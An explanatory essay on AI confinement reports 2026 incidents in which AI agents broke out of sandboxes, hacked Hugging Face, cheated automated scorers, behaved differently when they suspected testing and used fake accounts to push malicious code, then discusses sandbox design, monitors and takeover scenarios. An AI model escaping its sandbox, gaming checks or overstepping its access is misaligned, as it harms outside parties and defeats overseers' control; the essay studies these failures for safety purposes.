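News reports said the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought the AI had cheated at its assigned task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" as a description of behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the AI had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

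Much of the evidence that came out later supports Woodward. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, as one would expect if agents turned to cheating when they couldn't make progress honestly.

Time may explain part of the difference. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion, and an agent that cannot finish its task has longer to look around. OpenAI had also trained the research prototype to be persistent, but a similar case elsewhere suggests that time matters too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get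 into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

OpenAI's report says the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues differ slightly, concluding that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. Both accounts describe cheating, and both found that the agents were trying much more to deceive the scorer than to deceive any human.

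Other findings fit less well with the idea that the AI simply did what OpenAI had asked. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of the test, but joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its assigned task would not have done.

The agents' behaviour also partly matches the "basic AI drives" thesis. They acquired credentials, computers and allies because these helped with a mundane goal, as the thesis predicts. They showed less self-preservation than predicted, since some deliberately ended their own runs to help others.

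This evidence has limits. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was forbidden.

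The dispute matters less for designing a sandbox than for predicting when an agent will escape. A cheating agent and a rebellious one can leave by the same route, and Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way. But if frustration with impossible tasks is the usual cause of escapes, developers can reduce the risk by removing such tasks, though OpenAI says its training runs are too large for it to guarantee that every problem can be solved as intended.

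### OpenAI's new design

In response, OpenAI first removed the package service from the environment. It then described a redesign that bars high-risk work from any internet access, "direct or transitive". The agents had used transitive access, in which a sandbox has no internet connection of its own but can reach something that does.

The new design has four main parts:

- High-risk code runs inside virtual machines, which separate it from the computer underneath.
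- One layer of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and a separate layer protects the cluster of computers as a whole.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any shared service that the agents can still reach.
- Further controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing the network boundary.

Separate layers help only if no single failure defeats them all. In July, OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent that had broken out of its container, until it bypassed them through the package service. If two layers both make an exception for the same service, they offer little more protection than one layer against an agent that controls that service.

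Even the new design makes an exception by letting high-risk work use a service that provides stored internet content when a particular job needs it. Stored copies are safer than live connections, but agents will still share a service that OpenAI will have to defend against them.

OpenAI has also changed the rule that applied on 27 June, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company relies heavily on a second AI that reads the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening.

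### Open connections, and the air gaps that nobody tested

In other incidents in 2026, the AI had no barrier to break through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

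AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 real internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into real software and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. Under Yampolskiy's definition this was hardly an escape, because AISI had authorised the connection. AISI has since stopped providing internet access as standard.

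These cases are strong evidence that a sandbox on a networked computer is a weak barrier for capable agents. It can fail because permitted software has a flaw, a setting is wrong, or the people running it allow more than they should. Anthropic had written in its account of how it contains Claude that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

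None of the systems was behind an air gap, so the incidents are little evidence of how well one would work. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap its test, though he did not know the details of its setup. An air gap around the whole test environment would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face. It would also have prevented Anthropic's failures, because a wrong setting cannot connect a computer that has no network cable or wireless hardware.

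An air gap would not have stopped the agents from meeting on the package service if the service had been on their side of the gap. It also would not have protected any OpenAI systems on the same isolated network. Nobody has published a test of what agents like these would do when their only way out is a drive or a person.

### Anthropic's deliberately weak sandboxes

Incidents show that agents can get out, but not how often they would try, so Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure this. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the test works. A model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and something that would help with the task is left outside. The instructions don't tell the model to leave or give it permission to. A stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one, so nothing real is at risk.

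杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and "misaligned use", which means using it without reasonable justification. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

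*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives higher figures from a weakened-sandbox test that Anthropic reported when it released Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are probably higher because they count any use, justified or not.

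Both sets of results show a large improvement in behaviour, but the newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Under Yampolskiy's definition of confinement, even a harmless unauthorised exchange is an escape, so that rate is more relevant than the improvement.

When Anthropic described the sandbox to the models and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% or less. In preliminary experiments after its own incident, OpenAI found that its research models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the test when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of its commercial products.

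Small rates can still matter when a developer runs many agents. OpenAI started tens of thousands in its July experiments, and hundreds of agents took up one agent's discovery within hours. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.6% chance of misusing what they found outside, about 60 would do so. The real rate could be higher or lower, and Anthropic warns against treating its results as probabilities for ordinary use.

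Because Anthropic made these sandboxes easy to leave, the test measures whether a model will go through a gap it finds, not how strong a good sandbox is. In Chalmers's terms, the improvement is in the internal constraints, and Anthropic says it does not replace fixing the sandbox. Outside testers had earlier seen Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

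### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal states to look for suspicion that it was being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one audit. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

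One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task on which they often cheated, then told them in an added line that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

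If suspicion reduced Mythos 5.2's use of outside files and credentials by the same factor of about five, its true rate would be about 15% instead of 3.1%. That would be far more worrying, but still well below the 39% for Mythos 5, so suspicion on that scale could explain some of the improvement but not all of it. Nobody knows the right factor, and an explicit announcement may affect a model differently from its own guess.

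XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, which studied the same incident, disagree on whether newer models did better because of their training or because they recognised the test.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because the model may think that no real people will be harmed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

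Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation. AISI (2026) now holds that its test environments must prevent harm even when the models inside them behave unexpectedly.

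## Confinement, AI takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a company but came nowhere near taking over the world. Much of the older writing on confinement is about the danger of such a takeover. It suggests that an AI is less likely to dominate everyone else if it becomes superintelligent while confined than if it does so with an open connection to the world.

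### Decisive and major advantages

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". An AI, or the people who control one, can have this advantage even if they choose not to dominate anyone. The advantage also depends on how strong everyone else is, so an AI that could take over today's world might have no chance in a world full of AIs almost as capable.

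Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed some rough historical comparisons. One reader suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish. The first reader also suggested the United States just after the Second World War, when no other country had nuclear weapons. KatjaGrace found it plausible that the country could have dominated the world, but thought this would have been hard for a small group within it.

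An AI can cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world. For example, an AI without a decisive strategic advantage might start a nuclear war that also destroyed its own data centres. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala therefore introduced a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), his summary of a longer paper, Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

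An AI might reach this lower threshold without being superintelligent. Sotala suggests that skill in hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people might be enough, depending on the world's defences. He notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war. A developer who wants to prevent a major advantage therefore has to confine AI systems earlier, including those exceptional in only one field.

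### Why speed matters

A fast takeoff can turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose, as an illustration, that two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If an AI's ability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/d).

A six-month lead could be a slight edge or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast AI ability grows. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64, and if it doubles every week, the factor is about 67 million. However, no single number measures ability in this way, and nobody knows how much power a given lead would bring.

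Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as a proponent of the view that states can use powerful AI to gain a decisive advantage. A fast takeoff also gives everyone else less time to react. Barrett and Baum describe a hard takeoff as one that leaves people no opportunity to intervene. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, societies would have to make major decisions much faster than their institutions were designed for.

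Others doubt that a small lead would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels, and argues that people who want to race seem to assume that some level gives a decisive advantage over everyone at the level below. If progress is more continuous, no single step gives that advantage. A very advanced AI might then have a decisive advantage over today's systems but not over a rival slightly behind it.

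The size of the world economy is another obstacle. The reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who later helped to propose AI debate, replied that even that increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed that very fast gains in ability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The leading AI companies now spend many billions of dollars a year, so they would need a smaller increase.

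Slower progress might not remove the danger. Kokotajlo (2019) considered a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage. He later said his argument contained a big mistake and referred readers to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which still finds a reasonable chance of a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff, because one company could hoard its ideas for the few months or years that matter.

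### What a confined AI would lack

The argument for confinement starts from the premise that an AI can be highly capable without being powerful. To dominate the world, even a superintelligence would need things from outside, such as computers, money, information about its rivals, and people or machines to act for it. A confined AI gets only what its keepers authorise, so a takeoff inside the boundary is less likely to give it a decisive advantage. While the barrier holds, it also gives other projects time to catch up and researchers time to work on alignment.

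The conclusion follows almost automatically from Barrett and Baum's definition of confinement, which includes the aim of preventing a decisive advantage. Under Yampolskiy's definition, whether it holds depends on facts about the world.

An AI would fairly clearly benefit from outside resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, suggest that an AI could plausibly take control of computers on the internet to use their processing power. They mention the Slammer worm, malicious software that infected at least 75,000 machines within half an hour. An AI with no route to the internet would have only the computers its operators gave it.

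An isolated AI would also miss the benefits of trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall that an AI would gain little by improving itself alone, and would do better to specialize in what it does well and trade for the rest, as people and companies do. If Hall is right, an AI that can trade only with its keepers should improve more slowly than one that can trade with everyone. However, he also thought that a community of AIs trading with one another could improve rapidly and leave people behind. A company that runs thousands of agents inside one boundary may have created such a community there.

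The Spanish conquests support the claim that an AI would need helpers, since the Spanish relied on allies who joined them after they landed. In a later comment on KatjaGrace's post, Kokotajlo argued that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Confinement would make such allies harder to find, but an AI adviser might need only an authorised channel.

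### Ability gained inside the boundary

A confined AI could become so capable that its confinement no longer holds. Barrett and Baum distinguish three ways an AI could take off: running on more hardware, developing faster hardware, and writing better AI software. Confinement obstructs the first two, because the AI cannot take over outside computers or order chips from a factory. It does much less to prevent the third, because an AI can rewrite its software on the machines it already has, which may fill a data centre, without exchanging anything with the outside world.

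Sotala and Yampolskiy found a consensus that external constraints such as confinement might gain time with less advanced AI but would be useless against a true superintelligence. If so, confinement would be least reliable after a software-driven takeoff, which might also be the fastest kind. An AI that escaped then would still start with few outside resources, but it might soon acquire more.

One reply is to limit self-improvement as well. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, an AI gains a decisive advantage only if both the limits on takeoff and the containment of the resulting superintelligence fail. (They write "or" at one point, but their next sentence makes clear that both must fail.) If each had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 9% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since an AI that had already taken off would be better at escaping.

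Keepers can also slow a takeoff by making it depend on their approval. If people must do a fraction h of the original work of improving an AI, and the AI does the rest instantly, development is 1/h times as fast as when people did everything. For example, if checking and approving the AI's changes takes 5% of the original work, development can be at most 20 times as fast.

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that this kind of bottleneck could create a false sense of security. By the formula, reducing the human share of the work from 100% to 50% only doubles the speed of development, but reducing it from 50% to 1% multiplies the speed by another 50. A company in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to remove its last human reviewers just when they were slowing the takeoff the most.

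Physical experiments may be a harder bottleneck to remove. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a model of research to argue that fast-takeoff scenarios face a dilemma. If the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that chooses at random soon finds useful actions, so superintelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8. Intelligence makes a large difference only when there are many possible hypotheses and it is hard to tell which are right, but then the AI has to test them, and physical tests take time and equipment.

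In the model's most favourable case, the AI can perfectly predict the results of experiments nobody has done. This is unrealistically generous, according to the paper, because an AI that already knew so much would not face the uncertainty that makes intelligence valuable.

If this argument is right, it strengthens the case for confinement. A confined AI trying to develop a new weapon or material would need its keepers to run the experiments, and they could refuse at each step. But the argument applies only to takeoffs that depend on physical innovation. An AI could test new software on its own machines, and it might gain power without inventing anything physical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes an open research question about whether a national AI project could gain a decisive advantage through propaganda and persuasion.

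### What the delay is worth

Confinement could be worthwhile even if it only delayed an AI, because the delay would give rivals time to catch up. This should make a decisive advantage less likely, but it could make reckless attempts more likely. Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. If waiting would make its chances worse, each AI therefore has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success.

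An AI's early attempt to take over the world could fail and still kill millions of people. A delay might therefore reduce the risk that an AI gains a decisive advantage while increasing the risk that one uses a major advantage that isn't decisive. Confinement partly guards against this, because an AI behind a working barrier can do little and may not know how close its rivals are. The danger is greater if some AIs are confined and others are not.

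It also matters whether the AIs that catch up are safe. Barrett and Baum hope that some AIs could prevent others from gaining a decisive advantage, provided they are willing and able to. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the worry that a soft takeoff would produce many competing AIs, and that those least constrained by goals such as respecting human values would prevail. If all the rivals are misaligned, a delay may only result in several dangerous AIs instead of one.

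Delay can also make a later takeoff faster. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that an AI created earlier would probably take off more slowly because its hardware would be slower. The same reasoning might apply to an AI that its keepers hold back for several years while computers improve. They would have had longer to study it but would have less time to react if it got out.

How much a delay helps alignment depends on how long it is. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, about 14 years after its proposal, so that the world can prepare. A company that confines a new model for an extra six months could learn something useful about it, but would do little to delay superintelligence until 2040 unless other companies waited too.

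### Keepers who release the AI

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that confinement works only if the people who build an AI want to keep it confined. He and Yampolskiy describe several reasons why the builders might choose to let it out.

The most obvious reason to give an AI more control is money. A company could do better than its competitors by putting an AI in charge of more of its business, and the competitors would then feel pressure to do the same. Large companies might hesitate because a mistake could cost them so much, but start-ups have less to lose. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software fault, yet firms continued to let programs trade.

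Armies face similar pressure. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe American plans for human operators to supervise and step in only if something goes wrong, instead of ordering each potentially lethal action. Operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Other keepers might release an AI out of sympathy, because they thought it deserved freedom, or because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was safe. Someone close to death or losing a war might release even an AI they knew was dangerous, if it offered a small chance of survival. Sotala's 2018 summary adds criminals and terrorists to those who might release an AI.

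No single safeguard covers all these motives. Requiring several people to approve a release, as Guillotine does, would protect against one sympathetic employee, but it would not help much if the whole company wanted the profit or the whole government feared defeat. Laws could restrain companies, but a government losing a war might ignore its own laws.

The keepers might also give the AI control without releasing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, a program that advised doctors. Researchers had warned that doctors who came to trust it enough might follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. An official who wanted to avoid blame would also have reason to follow an AI's advice exactly.

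Sotala extends this to an AI that is officially only a company's adviser. If its advice has never been wrong, people may not want to risk their jobs by rejecting it. In one of his scenarios, Google follows such an adviser into increasingly questionable decisions until the company is the dominant world power. The AI is still confined, but it has a decisive strategic advantage because the company does what it recommends. To prevent this, the keepers would have to be willing and able to sometimes refuse good advice. That would be expensive, and competitors might not do the same.

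### When the keepers gain the advantage

Even if confinement worked perfectly, the people controlling the AI could gain a decisive advantage by using its answers to design weapons, plan military operations or make money. Sotala and Yampolskiy report one suggestion that the first team to build a safe question-answering AI could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI. Some people would see that as protecting the world, but it would require the team to have enormous power over everyone else.

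*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a national project that races to superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage for its country. The report opposes this strategy, partly because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so the country might be unable to use them as intended. Reliable confinement would weaken that objection, so it could make the race more attractive to a government that wanted to dominate others.

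Once a project had the advantage, it would be under pressure to use it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had their own nuclear weapons. The government did not attack, but its advantage was temporary. A project that expected its rivals to catch up would face a similar choice. Kokotajlo was more hopeful that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of taking over the world.

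Secrecy could make the keepers' lead last longer. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that a project that hoards its innovations is the only one that can use them, but it loses the income from selling them and so may fall behind. Confinement would probably have both effects, since it would make the AI's ideas less likely to leak and the AI harder to sell. A company that depended on customers might lose its lead, but a government project with a large budget might not.

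According to *Against racing to AGI*, countries that fear falling behind may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes against a rival's AI project. Confining the AI would not reassure them if they feared the project's owners more than the AI itself. Even if they feared the AI, they would need to verify that the confinement worked, and a secretive project would be reluctant to allow inspections.

Confinement can make an AI less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it can also make it easier for people to gain one. Whether everyone else is better off then depends on who those people are, how long they keep control and whether anyone can hold them to account.

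### Ten projects instead of one

A project that confines its own AI cannot control what other projects do. Sotala observes that one cautious group's success may achieve little if another group later sets its AI free. Barrett and Baum suggest that some projects might use no containment at all because they are unable to, expect it to fail, or want their AI to gain a decisive advantage.

Suppose, as an illustration, that there are ten projects, each of which has a 95% chance of keeping its AI confined for a year. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The result changes if the failures are related or some projects are more careful than others:

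| Assumption | Chance that all ten AIs stay confined |
|---|---|
| Each project has a 95% chance, independently, for one year | 60% |
| The same, but for five years | 8% |
| Each has a 95% chance, but they all fail together or not at all | 95% |
| Each has a 95% chance, but no two ever fail in the same year | 50% |
| Nine have a 99% chance and one has 59%, independently | 54% |

Failures are likely to be correlated, because projects use similar software, hire from the same pool of people and react to one another. If all ten relied on the same sandbox, one flaw could cause all ten to fail. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, which is still one every two years. It makes a year without any escape more likely, but a bad year could bring ten at once. Several escapes at once might be much harder to deal with than the same number spread over many years.

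Competition can also make one failure lead to another. If a company releases its AI and starts winning customers, the others may decide that they must release theirs too. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar concern about arms races, in which each developer takes a risk because it thinks another will take it first.

In the table's last row, the projects' average chance of success is still 95%, but unequal care lowers the chance that all of them succeed. Even if the nine careful projects never failed, that chance could not exceed 59%. Improving the least careful project therefore helps more than making the others nearly perfect, but that project may also be the hardest to influence. Barrett and Baum propose review boards that could require projects to use containment, but acknowledge that one country's board might have no authority over projects elsewhere and might overlook secret ones.

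Sotala and Yampolskiy recommend making confinement software that is cheap and easy to use. A project that achieved general AI unexpectedly might not have invested much in security, and its AI might still be weak enough for simple barriers to work. They are cautious about this recommendation, however, because such software might convince researchers that they had done enough.

The projects also differ in how much harm a failure could do. An AI that escapes from the leading project is more likely to gain a decisive advantage than one that escapes from a project far behind, since the latter would face more capable AIs. A trailing project's AI could still gain a major advantage if it were unusually good at something dangerous. Confining only the leading project's AI might therefore prevent world domination but not a catastrophe.

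### Whether the leading systems are confined

The argument applies only if the barrier is in place while the AI is improving fastest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that a national project would first automate AI development itself, and then the development of other technologies. An AI that automates AI development has to read its developer's code, run experiments and use large numbers of computers, so its keepers would be giving it the resources needed for a software takeoff.

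Developers could draw the boundary around the whole laboratory and keep the AI's work inside. This would still deny the AI outside computers, money and allies. But the boundary would then enclose many services and employees, each of which could become a way out, and the laboratory would have to strictly separate its research systems from the rest of its business.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading developers had not achieved this. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes included an unreleased research prototype, and in October Anthropic was still only planning to run some of its models in isolated environments.

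These companies did restrict their models, with sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic. In 2016, Sotala wrote that AI research involved no confinement safeguards because the systems were nowhere near general intelligence, and he hoped that researchers would add safeguards as their systems became more capable. Researchers have since added some, but they have also given those systems much more to do and more ways to reach the outside world.

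A developer might plan to isolate its models fully once a takeoff begins, but it may not recognise when one has begun. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a takeoff that seems soft for ten years and then becomes hard after a breakthrough in hardware. They count a takeoff as hard if it takes a few years or less, and cite a stricter definition of months or less. Anthropic needed about five months just to go from doubting that isolated networks were feasible to having prototypes.
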